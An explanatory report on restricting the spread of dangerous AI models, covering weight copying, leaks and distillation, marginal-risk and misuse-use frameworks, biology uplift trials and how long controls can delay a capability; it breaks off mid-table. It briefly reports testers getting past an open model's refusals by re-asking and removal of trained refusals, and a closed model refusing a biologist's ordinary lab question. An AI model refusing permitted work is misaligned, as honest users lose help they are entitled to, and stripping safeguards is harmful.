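# Limiting the spread of dangerous AI tools that are easy to copy

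## How AI tools are copied, and what makes one dangerous

An AI model is a computer file made up mostly of numbers, called weights, which the developer's computers adjust during training until the model performs well. Some models can now break into simulated company networks without human help, and developers have not been able to rule out that some could help a novice make a biological weapon. The United States government and several AI companies have therefore tried to restrict the most capable models to approved users. This kind of policy is usually called nonproliferation, after the effort to limit nuclear weapons, although a model, unlike a warhead, costs almost nothing to copy.

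### Weights, and the cost of copying them

When someone types a question into a chatbot, a computer turns the words into numbers, combines those numbers with the model's weights in a long series of multiplications and additions, and turns the result back into words. The weights contain everything the model learned in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

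The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Once the model's weights exist, they are easy to copy. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each and fit on an ordinary hard disk.

Running a large model costs more than storing it. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculated that even a compressed version of the same Llama model needs at least eight high-end Nvidia chips, or about $200,000 of hardware, excluding servers and electricity. Most people couldn't afford to buy that equipment, but they could rent it. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight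 Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that one long attempt at breaking into a simulated company network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the American company Anthropic. An attempt with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a less capable Chinese model that anyone can download, cost an estimated $1.19 at the advertised price.

So nearly all the expense falls on whoever trains the model first. Every later holder pays only to run it.

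### What a developer can still do after release

With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights, and users reach the model only through the developer's servers or a partner's. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, run and change. (People often call these models "open source", but most are not. Open source normally means that the training code and data are public too, and developers usually hold those back.)

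Suppose that a month after release, a developer finds that its model will help with a type of attack that nobody had thought to test for. If the model is closed, the developer can search its records for people who have already tried it and ban them. It can also add a filter that blocks such requests, retrain the model to refuse them, or switch the model off, and the change reaches every user at once. If the model is open-weight, the developer can publish a corrected version and hope that people adopt it, but existing copies of the old version will remain on people's disks.

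Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, list five properties that set open models apart, including that developers can neither withdraw a model nor monitor its use. Both limits have small exceptions. Websites that distribute models can delete their copies, which deters casual users. Companies that rent out ready-to-use models know which ones they are running and could cooperate with the developer. Neither measure affects copies on private machines. Licence terms do not help much either. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, cite allegations that Meta's models served Chinese military purposes even though the licence explicitly forbade it.

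Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. They include trained refusals, filters on inputs and outputs, and account monitoring. Filters and monitoring run on the developer's servers, so they are not included when a model's weights are published, and anyone who has the weights can remove the trained refusals. The safeguards may be weak even before anyone removes them. AISI found that they barely hindered its tests of recent open-weight models. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past that by asking again. A more robust approach is to leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that this resists tampering about ten times better than defences added after training, though it may reduce some useful abilities.

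Closed models are still not safe. Bengio and colleagues also report that people who try to trick them into giving harmful answers still succeed at a high rate. But the developer of a closed model has the advantage of being able to notice these attempts and respond.

Users of open models want the same properties that worry governments. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending patient records to anyone. Because a released model cannot be withdrawn, the hospital can build on it knowing that no company will alter or retire it. Researchers can repeat each other's experiments on the same model and study its internal workings in ways that closed developers rarely allow. People who could never afford to train a model can adapt an existing one to a minority language. Kapoor and colleagues add the political benefit that others can set their own limits on what an open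 model may do, whereas the developer of a closed model alone sets them for every user.

### How a capability spreads

The simplest way for a model to spread is for its developer to release the weights, which the developer can do alone. Weights can also get out against the developer's wishes, as LLaMA's did in the best-known case.

In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a set of four models with between 7 and 65 billion weights. It offered the weights only to researchers it approved case by case. According to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, someone then posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Copies spread by torrent, a method in which users pass pieces of a file directly to one another, so there is no central server to shut down. Centre for Future Generations' *AI governance challenges part 3* reports that this happened about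 a week after the announcement. Meta acknowledged that some people had tried to get around the approval process and defended its release strategy as a balance between responsibility and openness. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that the model was now "in the worst place of all", still relatively closed to the general public but available to every malicious actor who looked for it.

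In June 2023, U.S. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that Meta should have known its LLaMA model would spread. Their criticism was reasonable, since a single careless or dishonest recipient is enough to leak a model. But they mostly feared spam, fraud, malware and harassment, and LLaMA was weak by the standards of 2026. The episode is good evidence of how fast leaked weights spread, but not of how much damage they do.

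Theft would have the same result, and the thief might get a much better model. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed public case of stolen weights as of December 2025. They also warned that AI data centres may not withstand the most sophisticated attackers, and that some necessary protections, such as securing the hardware supply chain, would probably take years.

A developer can also acquire some of a model's abilities without access to its weights. In distillation, the developer collects a stronger model's outputs and trains its own model to imitate them. In an early example from March 2023, Stanford researchers spent less than $600 to train a LLaMA model on text from OpenAI's system, and called the result Alpaca. They soon took Alpaca offline over safety concerns, but according to the Centre for Future Generations, the instructions for recreating it remained on the web.

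Distillation can copy only the skills that appear in the teacher model's answers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* uses this limit to explain why Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, could do well on standard tests but lag at hacking. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with attacks, so a collection of Claude's answers would contain little such help. This explanation is plausible but not established. If it is right, the safeguards on a closed model also slow the spread of its most dangerous skills.

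The last route is independent development, in which a rival reaches the same capability by its own work, so even perfect security at the first developer would not prevent it. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and thought it so dangerous that it launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out the same month, and sceptics quoted in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* pointed out that it performed about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests.

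The main complication for any policy of restriction is that it can stop every copy of one model without stopping the capability, because a different model may be able to do the same task. Anthropic limits access to a later model, Claude Mythos 5, and in June 2026 the US government ordered the company to bar foreign nationals from it. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks. According to Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026), Kimi completed the whole attack on a small corporate network in three of ten attempts and Mythos in two; on a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos not at all. These differences mean little with so few attempts, so the results support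 only the claim that the models are comparable. The networks also had no human defenders. Still, the restrictions on Mythos did not apply to Kimi, which has its own weights.

The restriction may still have achieved something. Neither model could complete AISI's hardest network, which two newer closed models from OpenAI had already completed. The capability that was public by December roughly matched that of the best closed models in June, a lag consistent with AISI's July estimate of four to seven months.

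### Dual use, and three kinds of tool

Nearly every capability in this debate is dual use, meaning that it serves both legitimate and seriously harmful ends. A model that finds an unknown flaw in a program can help the program's owner repair it or a thief exploit it, and finding the flaw takes the same work in either case. In 2025 Google's Big Sleep, an AI system that looks for such flaws, reportedly foiled an attempt to exploit one, which a model unable to find flaws could not have helped to do.

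How far the label "dangerous" applies depends on the tool. Mythos and Kimi are general models that write letters, summarise contracts and debug software, and dangerous capabilities are a small part of what they do. Restricting such a model outright would also take away its harmless uses, so developers try to block particular requests instead.

A specialised research model performs a narrower range of tasks. A biologist might use one trained on genetic sequences to predict how a mutation changes a protein. Such a model has fewer users, and they are easier to identify, so restricting it would inconvenience fewer people. But its useful and dangerous capabilities may be almost identical. In that case no filter can separate them, because the only difference is the user's purpose, which the model cannot reliably check.

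Some tools exist for a single illegal purpose. Solaiman and colleagues describe deepfake applications that people have used to make sexual images of others, including children, without consent. Banning an application designed for that takes nothing away from legitimate users. But a ban may not accomplish much, because such an application is often just a simple interface to a general image model, which remains available for someone else to build on.

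### The two dangers that dominate the debate

Most arguments about restricting AI tools concern cyberattacks and biological attacks. Bengio and colleagues tabulate the safety policies of twelve AI developers, and ten of the developers name both.

The evidence on cyberattacks is more direct. Security analyses by AI companies indicate that criminals and state-linked groups already use AI. In October 2026, so many critical software flaws came to light at once that people began to speak of "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) saw this as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise, but he was less sure how much harm had followed. Defenders can start to repair a flaw once it is disclosed, and he read reports of overstretched emergency teams as a sign that the system was working.

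The evidence on biological weapons consists mostly of tests. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out through testing that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing such weapons. This is weaker evidence than a finding that the models do help. An attacker would also need materials and laboratory work, which a downloaded model cannot supply. Concern persists because the possible harm is so large and because a developer cannot take back an open-weight model after learning that it is dangerous.

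Whether governments should try to slow the spread of such tools depends first on how much danger a release adds to what people can already do, and on how long a restriction would hold before someone else caught up. To justify even an effective restriction, a government would have to address whether it may limit what many honest people do because a few others would cause harm, and whether publishing a model's weights is a form of speech, as some have argued about encryption software. Controls on nuclear weapons, dangerous pathogens and hacking tools offer precedents, but it is not obvious which of them AI resembles. Governments would also have to work out which companies, chips and countries they can reach, who should have access to capabilities withheld from the public, and whether they should instead focus on preparing for when everyone has them.

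## When a capability is dangerous enough to restrict

People committed fraud, broke into computers and studied dangerous viruses long before AI models could help them. The case for restricting a model therefore depends on how much harm people could not have done without it, weighed against what honest users would lose. Both are hard to measure, and much of the disagreement about open-weight models comes from people estimating them differently.

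### Marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues use the term marginal risk for the risk that open models add to what closed models or older technology, such as web search, already make possible. A model that repeats what Wikipedia explains about a virus has a marginal risk near zero, even if the subject is alarming. They propose six steps for estimating marginal risk and illustrate them with examples, including sexual images that people make of others without consent.

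1. Identify the threat: who would do the harm, and how. Here it is mostly individuals or online groups who alter pictures of people they know or of public figures.
2. Establish the existing risk. People have long made such images with Photoshop, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 with older AI techniques.
3. List the existing defences. Social media platforms can remove the images, and a nonprofit called Stop NCII coordinates removals across platforms.
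4. Look for evidence of added risk. Someone can adapt an open image model to depict one particular person, after which people with no skill can use it. Several real incidents had already occurred.
5. Judge how easily society could defend itself against the added risk. Many of these models run on a phone or laptop, so stopping their spread is not feasible. Acting against the versions that someone has tailored for abuse is more practical.
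6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. Better safeguards on future models, for instance, would do nothing about the models already in circulation.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk here was considerable. They judged it low for automated searches for software flaws, partly because they knew of no case in which criminals had used an open model this way, and partly because attackers and defenders already had good tools. That judgement, made in February 2024, rested on their stated assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Open models have since become much better at hacking, so that assumption needs to be checked again.

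They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. Those six were not necessarily wrong, but they could not show by themselves that open models had made matters worse.

Whether a capability is dangerous enough to restrict depends heavily on the point of comparison. If ten open models can already answer a dangerous question, an eleventh adds almost no danger. But if each of the ten was only slightly better than the one before, every developer could have offered the same excuse. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, reject the excuse for this reason. They think a researcher should ignore the likelihood that someone else will soon publish the same thing, and ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" That is good advice when members of a field will follow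 a common rule, but it is less helpful to a developer whose rivals will publish regardless, since holding back alone may forfeit the benefits and prevent very little harm.

### Misuse prevented and legitimate use lost

How much marginal risk is acceptable depends on how valuable the model is, and even a low risk can be too high if the model is useless. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework provides no way to weigh risk against value. Anderljung and Hazell (2023) offer one, the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*.

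It multiplies two ratios. The value ratio is the total harm from misuse divided by the total benefit from legitimate use. The targetedness ratio is the share of the harm that a restriction removes, divided by the share of the benefit that it removes. Their product is the amount of harm prevented for each unit of benefit lost:

harm prevented ÷ benefit lost = value ratio × targetedness ratio

A result above 1 favours the restriction. Targetedness depends on how much more often the restriction catches a misuse than a legitimate use, and on how much it hinders each.

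Many restrictions on AI are badly targeted. An email meant to steal a password can look much like a marketing email, so a filter strict enough to stop thieves would also block many marketers. Biologists have a similar complaint. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) describes a small test in which the molecular biologist Joshua Quick asked several models about a method of preparing clinical samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open-weight, answered, and Quick graded each answer 85%. DeepSeek's answer cost five cents. This was one question with one judge, but the restriction hindered an honest user and would not have delayed a dishonest one for long.

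Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer can either publish a model or limit it to approved users. A public model would bring legitimate users $400 million a year, but criminals would use it for 50 attacks a year costing $5 million each, or $250 million. Limiting access would prevent 60% of the attacks and remove 20% of the legitimate benefit. The value ratio (harm to benefit) is 250 ÷ 400, or about 0.6, and the targetedness ratio (share of harm prevented to share of benefit lost) is 60 ÷ 20, or 3. Their product is about 1.9, which is above 1, so the restriction is worthwhile because it prevents $150 million of harm a year and costs $80 million.

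Now suppose a rival has published a similar model. Attackers use it to carry out four in five of the attacks the restriction would have stopped, so the restriction prevents only $30 million of harm. If it still costs legitimate users $80 million, it does more harm than good.

Finally, suppose the restriction also lowers the yearly chance of a pandemic costing $5 trillion by 1 in 50,000, even with the rival's model available. That reduction is worth $100 million a year on average, so the restriction's benefits again exceed its costs.

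| Invented case | Harm prevented per year | Benefit lost per year | Net effect of restricting |
|---|---|---|---|
| No substitute for the model | $150 million | $80 million | +$70 million |
| Attackers have a close substitute | $30 million | $80 million | −$50 million |
| Close substitute, and a slightly lower chance of a pandemic | $130 million | $80 million | +$50 million |

The substitute makes the restriction not worthwhile only because the honest users in this example did not switch to it. If they had switched as readily as the attackers, the restriction would have cost them $16 million and still been worthwhile. In practice, honest users may well switch more slowly, since companies have to consider their lawyers, customers and existing software, concerns that criminals mostly don't have.

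The pandemic figure is more troublesome. If the restriction lowered the chance of a pandemic by 1 in 500,000 instead of 1 in 50,000, the reduction would be worth only $10 million, too little to justify the restriction. No test can tell those two probabilities apart. Anyone who includes a large enough disaster in the calculation can get almost any answer by adjusting its probability, which nobody has measured. But leaving the disaster out means assuming its probability is zero, which is also a guess.

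Anderljung and Hazell do not expect decision-makers to have exact figures, but they argue that restricting a capability makes most sense when the harm is very large, the restriction barely affects legitimate use, and later measures would be inadequate. Societies usually prefer later measures, such as punishing burglars rather than rationing crowbars, because intent is much easier to judge once someone has acted. Nuclear weapons are an exception because neither defence nor later punishment is adequate. Anderljung and Hazell suggest similar treatment for AI models that design drug molecules, since these models can also design poisons. A developer could keep such a model on its own servers, withhold the most toxic results, and approve access for researchers who work on antidotes.

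### Whether openness favours defenders

The invented example left out the possibility that publication helps people defend themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe studied when published research helps defenders more than attackers. Attackers gain most if they are skilled enough to apply the research but not to discover it, a range the two call the "Goldilocks zone". For model weights, that zone includes anyone who can afford to run a model but not to train one. Defenders gain only if a remedy exists and they can get it to the people who need it.

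Software flaws usually meet both conditions. The software's maker can often write a correction, called a patch, within weeks. The patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw on their own, so keeping quiet does not protect users for long. Security researchers therefore normally warn the maker first and publish later.

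Publishing a way to make a dangerous virus may help scientists prepare a vaccine, but for some viruses, including HIV, nobody has managed to make one. Even a successful vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and given to people one at a time. Physical locks have a milder version of the same problem. In 2003 a researcher published a method for working out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, and the only complete remedy was to replace the system.

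Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would help security less in AI than in ordinary software, because AI misuse often exploits social habits that nobody can patch, such as trusting a familiar voice. They were writing in 2020, mostly about systems that imitated people. The case for publication is stronger for a model that finds software flaws, since programmers can repair them. But the usual argument for disclosure concerns one flaw at a time, and a model may find hundreds in a week, which may be more than people can write and install patches for in that time.

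In July 2026 this became a public dispute between AI companies. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) traces the dispute to the release of Kimi K3, which performed almost as well as the best American models and alarmed Silicon Valley. About 270 companies and other organisations, including Nvidia, Meta, Google and OpenAI, signed an open letter, which appeared on Microsoft's website as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". They argue that if attackers have advanced AI, defenders need comparable models to detect and rehearse attacks. They add that outsiders can find and fix the weaknesses of an open model, whereas relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

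Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, did not sign the letter. In a reply on Anthropic's website, he agreed with much of it, including its claims about competition and customers' control, and denied ever having called for a ban on open weights. But he did not accept that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite at least as likely. In biology, he argued, a sufficiently capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while a defence would take years, as it did even when the US government rushed to produce COVID vaccines. He wanted to settle the matter by testing both open and closed models before release.

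The two sides are partly arguing about different threats, since the letter's argument about defenders concerns cyberattacks and Amodei's best counterexample concerns disease. Judging by what Shevlane and Dafoe say about patches and vaccines, each side has chosen the case that suits its conclusion. Even for cyberattacks, the letter's argument is incomplete, because defenders could get the capable models they need through approved access without everyone else getting the weights. The signatories would presumably reply that no approval scheme can find all the small companies, hospitals and volunteers who maintain software.

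Both sides have money at stake. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that developers of closed models stand to benefit from more scrutiny of open ones. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, is among the critics who warn of regulatory capture, in which rules meant for safety end up protecting the largest companies. On the other side, signatories such as Nvidia and Microsoft sell the chips and computing power that people need to run open models.

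### What tests have found

OpenAI conducted one of the most thorough published studies of marginal risk before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) considered an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars who could not build such a model from scratch. They altered gpt-oss to make it as capable as they could in biology and hacking, then compared it with existing models.

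The altered model did worse than o3 on all but one of OpenAI's biology tests. OpenAI had already judged o3, a closed model, to be below its "High" level of risk. A model reaches that level in biology if it can meaningfully help novices create a known biological threat. On tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, the altered model did about as well as o3 and roughly three to five points better than DeepSeek R1, an open-weight Chinese model. In hacking, neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release would add little to existing risk, and this contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

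OpenAI was judging its own product, its tests only approximated real attacks, and some of the differences were within the margin of error. The team also did not alter the rival open models in the same way, so it probably underestimated what attackers could already do, which would overstate the risk the release added. The study's method has held up better than its reassurance about hacking, since anyone can now download Kimi K3.1 Pro. Wallace and colleagues had warned developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk, because a series of small increases could reach a dangerous level without any single release standing out.

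Two biology studies from February 2026 tested how much AI helps beginners, and their results differ sharply. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices worked on biology problems at a computer. Those with AI answered over 17% correctly, against about 5% for those with only the internet. AI multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about four (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). On a test of practical virology problems, AI raised the average score from 5% to 28%. The exception was a test that required long written answers, on which the two groups did about equally well.

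The other study took place in a physical laboratory. The research group Active Site randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use the internet alone or the internet plus AI, and gave them eight weeks to attempt tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus. According to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), 5.2% of the AI group (about four people) completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of the internet group (about five). With so few successes, the trial could have missed a substantial effect in either direction. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* adds that the AI group had more success on 16 of 17 steps, although the overall trend was not statistically significant.

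The result surprised people who had been following test scores. One of the trial's leaders, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, recalled that o3 had outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. A common explanation is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire only through laboratory work. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, read the participants' conversations with the models and found that frequent wrong advice was another cause. Models from 2026 were more accurate. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that inexperience is also a weak safeguard because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. Although the trial is decent evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn beginners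 into virologists, it is therefore poor evidence about the models of late 2026.

Experts are a concern as well as beginners. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could support the development of biological weapons (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, 2026). Trials with novices cannot measure how much a model helps someone who already has the skills. Anthropic could block these users only because Claude is a closed model.

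Estimating deaths from test results requires many more assumptions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports one attempt, in which forecasters predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future repeat of the laboratory trial found that AI made novices five times as successful.

An AI safety researcher made a bolder estimate in 2025. If developers openly released models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons, about 100,000 more people would die each year than if only well-guarded closed models had that ability. That figure is an average over many years with no deaths and very rare pandemics that kill millions. The researcher took COVID's death toll as about 30 million and assumed that open release would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by somewhat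 more than 0.1 percentage points. A rise of exactly 0.1 percentage points gives 30,000 deaths a year, so reaching 100,000 requires a rise about three times as large, or some pandemics worse than COVID. The least certain input is the number of people who are both competent enough and willing to try. If epidemics killed the same share of the population today as they have on average since 1900, they would kill about 2.4 million people a year, and 100,000 more would be an increase of about 4%.

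The same researcher still thought that such releases would probably do more good than harm. Open models let people outside the AI companies study how to keep AI systems under control, and they make the public more aware of what AI can do. The researcher put the chance of AI systems taking power from humans at roughly 30%, so even a slight reduction in that risk could save more lives than the pandemics would take. But the deaths would be a grave harm and the benefit was uncertain, and the researcher declined to campaign for or against such releases. The researcher also expected to oppose open release once models could greatly speed up AI research itself. Critics replied that safety researchers had hardly used the largest open models and mostly worked with smaller ones, which are less dangerous. Anyone who thinks an AI takeover is unlikely, or that companies could give outside researchers better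 access to closed models, can accept the estimate of deaths and still conclude that open release would do more harm than good.

### Setting a threshold

The US government considered whether to restrict open weights in 2024, when there was even less evidence. The Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) compared three policies: restricting the weights of the most capable models, monitoring them, and promoting openness. In *Policy Approaches and Recommendations*, NTIA favoured monitoring. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It advised the government to collect and evaluate evidence and keep the ability to act. It also worried that an American restriction would achieve little if other countries kept publishing weights, and might drive researchers and investment abroad.

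In a passage that the Center for Cybersecurity Policy quotes, NTIA did recommend considering intervention later, once the marginal risks "substantially outweigh the marginal benefit". That is a high bar, and no test can directly show when it has been met. A more practical suggestion was to watch the leading closed models for early warning, since open models would probably match them within months or years. AISI's estimate that open models lag by four to seven months in hacking supports this.

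A framework from November 2026 tries to describe the threshold itself. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, wrote it for Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models. They ask developers to consider four things together:

- The deployment environment is where and under what oversight people will use the model. For an open-weight model, that could be anywhere, with no oversight at all.
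- The threat source is whoever or whatever might cause the harm, from ordinary users to groups with the resources of an AI company. Publishing weights reaches all of them at once, and an expert team can remove the safeguards and pass its version on to people who could not have done so themselves.
- The enabling capability is what the model can do. Tse and colleagues want developers to judge this by the most that a well-resourced attacker could get out of the weights, not by how the model behaves on the day of release.
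- Societal resilience is a society's ability to withstand and recover from the harm, for instance because companies that make DNA to order check what their customers are asking for.

A model crosses the threshold when the danger from the first three exceeds what the society can absorb. The same model could therefore be acceptable in a well-prepared country and unacceptable in a poorly prepared one, which is a problem if people in both can download it. By the same test, an open-weight model should reach the threshold at a lower capability than a closed one.

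The framework then sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. Developers may publish a green model's weights in full, with ordinary precautions. They should release a yellow model in stages or only to vetted users, and should not release a red one. Z.AI released its model GLM-5.3 in stages. It let selected security partners evaluate the model first, then widened access, and finally published the weights. Tse and colleagues also recommend periodic reviews of the total risk from successive releases, which addresses the concern that risk could build up through many small steps.

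The developer must weigh the four considerations using "holistic judgment", with no formula for combining them, so two careful companies could put the same model in different zones. A company that wants to publish has a reason to prefer the green zone.

### The burden of proof

When it is unclear how dangerous a capability is, the decision to restrict it depends largely on who has to produce more evidence. The signatories of the open letter want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", which would require a government to show damage before acting. NTIA's standard also favoured openness in cases of doubt. The companies that added biological safeguards in 2025 without proof of danger took the opposite approach.

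There are good reasons to put the burden of proof on the government. Identifiable people lose something as soon as a restriction takes effect, while the harm it is meant to prevent may never happen. Almost any powerful technology could contribute to some imaginable catastrophe, so if officials only had to show that a catastrophe was possible, they could ban whatever they liked, perhaps encouraged by companies that wanted less competition.

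The argument for putting the burden of proof on the developer is that, before release, only the developer has the weights, so only the developer can test the model or let others test it. A developer who wrongly holds back a model can also correct the mistake by publishing it later, whereas a published model cannot be taken back. But waiting leaves people without the model in the meantime, and it achieves little if a rival is about to publish something equivalent.

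A single rule for every kind of harm would work badly. Waiting for demonstrated harm is reasonable with fraud, because evidence comes from many small incidents and a government can respond to the early ones before the total becomes enormous. With an engineered pandemic, the first demonstration might be the disaster, so waiting for it would in effect rule out acting in time.

For that narrow class of dangers, the developer of a leading open-weight model should have to present evidence before release: a worst-case study like OpenAI's, comparisons with what people can already download, and trials of how much current models help in a real laboratory. If the evidence shows no important increase in danger, the government should need a strong reason to restrict the release. If it shows that the model gives would-be mass killers substantial help they cannot get elsewhere, the developer should have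 to justify publishing it. Many results will fall in between because the tests are noisy. The strength of the case for restriction will then depend largely on how soon someone else will publish a model that can do the same.

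## How long a restriction can delay the spread of a capability

A government may restrict advanced AI to keep its rivals from having models as good as the best ones, or to keep a particular capability, such as breaking into a company's network without human help, out of most people's hands. The best models keep improving, so a restriction could in principle keep rivals six months behind them for decades. But it can only delay the spread of a particular capability, because everyone else's models also keep improving and will eventually reach it.

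Keeping closed models ahead of open-weight models does not necessarily stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. In December 2026, AISI reported that the gap between the two in hacking had "broadly held" since July. But the open models had also become much better at hacking. If an open model can break into a company's network, the company is no safer just because closed models are more capable.

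The danger from a model depends on what it can do, so even one well behind the frontier can do a lot of damage. Programmers sometimes publish the fix for a flaw in the Firefox browser before the updated browser reaches users. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the open-weight GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each, and the attacks needed only one click from the victim. Keeping closed models ahead still has some value for safety, because defenders can use the newest ones to look for flaws before attackers have anything as good.

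### Why a fixed capability gets cheaper

Once one company has shown that a capability is possible, the cost of reproducing it tends to fall. In *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) attributes this to better hardware, more efficient algorithms and the spread of knowledge.

Training a model takes an enormous number of calculations, mostly multiplications and additions. Newer chips do more calculations per dollar, and better training methods need fewer to reach the same result. These gains multiply, so if a dollar buys 1.5 times as many calculations next year and better methods need only a third as many, the cost of reaching the same result falls to about 22% of what it was. At that pace, the cost halves every five and a half months.

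Distillation saves more money, because a developer who trains a model on a stronger model's answers can skip some of the work of finding good ones. Knowledge spreads through published research and employees who change jobs. Even an announcement without technical details helps other teams, because they have more reason to keep paying for attempts once they know something can be done.

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic used roughly 3.3 × 10²⁵ calculations to train Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and that DeepSeek used about an eighth as many to train a version of R1 released that May. The two models scored the same on Epoch AI's general index of ability. This comparison exaggerates how quickly the computation needed to reach a given ability usually falls, because it pairs a leading model that took a lot of computation with a later one that took unusually little. Computation is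 also only part of the cost of developing a model, and the estimate for Claude is uncertain.

### The delay from raising the cost

Some controls make a capability more expensive without making it unobtainable. A country that cannot legally buy the best chips, for instance, can use larger numbers of worse ones or pay smugglers. Suppose the cost of reaching a capability halves every T months, and a control multiplies that cost by k. The cost then has to halve log₂ k more times to get back to where it would have been, and each halving takes T months:

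delay = T × log₂ k

If T is 6 months and k is 8, the delay is 18 months, because 8 is 2 × 2 × 2 and each factor of 2 adds 6 months.

Suppose a capability costs $100 million today and a criminal group has $10 million. Without the control, the cost would fall to the group's budget in about 20 months. If the control raises today's cost to $800 million, the group has to wait about 38 months. A poorer group with $1 million would have to wait about 58 months instead of about 40. The control delays both groups by 18 months.

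The returns from tightening a control diminish quickly. Doubling its severity adds only another six months of delay, and a five-year delay would require a control that multiplied costs by about a thousand.

The formula also overestimates the delay for anyone who is already rich. A government with $1 billion to spend could pay the $800 million immediately, and a company with $400 million would wait only six months. This kind of control therefore delays states and large companies least, although they are often the main worry.

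Another assumption is that T and k stay constant. A shortage of chips might slow a country's research, which would lengthen T, or push its engineers to find more efficient methods, which would shorten it. Smuggling and domestic chip production can reduce k. The delay depends on the value of k when an actor is close to affording the capability, rather than its value when the control began. If k has fallen from 8 to 2 by then, the delay is six months.

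The most serious problem is that costs do not always fall smoothly. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the cost to everyone else drops immediately to the cost of running the model. If a developer not covered by the restriction publishes an equivalent model after five months, the delay for anyone willing to use that model is five months, not 18.

Good measurements of T for dangerous capabilities are scarce. The closest are prices that AISI published in July 2026 for pairs of models, covering hacking tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17, and GLM-5.2, released four months later, cost $6.12. Taken at face value, the DeepSeek comparison implies that the price halves about every month, and the GLM comparison implies about every three months. A control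 with a k of 8 would then delay the spread by about three months or nine months, respectively. But these are advertised prices for using a model, which depend partly on how much profit each company wants. They are weak evidence of the cost of training an equivalent model, so the six months in the example remains an assumption.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Another approach is to ignore costs and measure the lag between a capability's first appearance in a closed model and its appearance in an open-weight one. Epoch AI does this with a general index that combines many tests. It also has a hacking index. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that GLM-5.3 scored as high on that index as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Published estimates of the lag range from about three months to ten months.

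| What the test measured | Date of estimate | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General ability (Epoch AI) | October 2025 | about 3 months |
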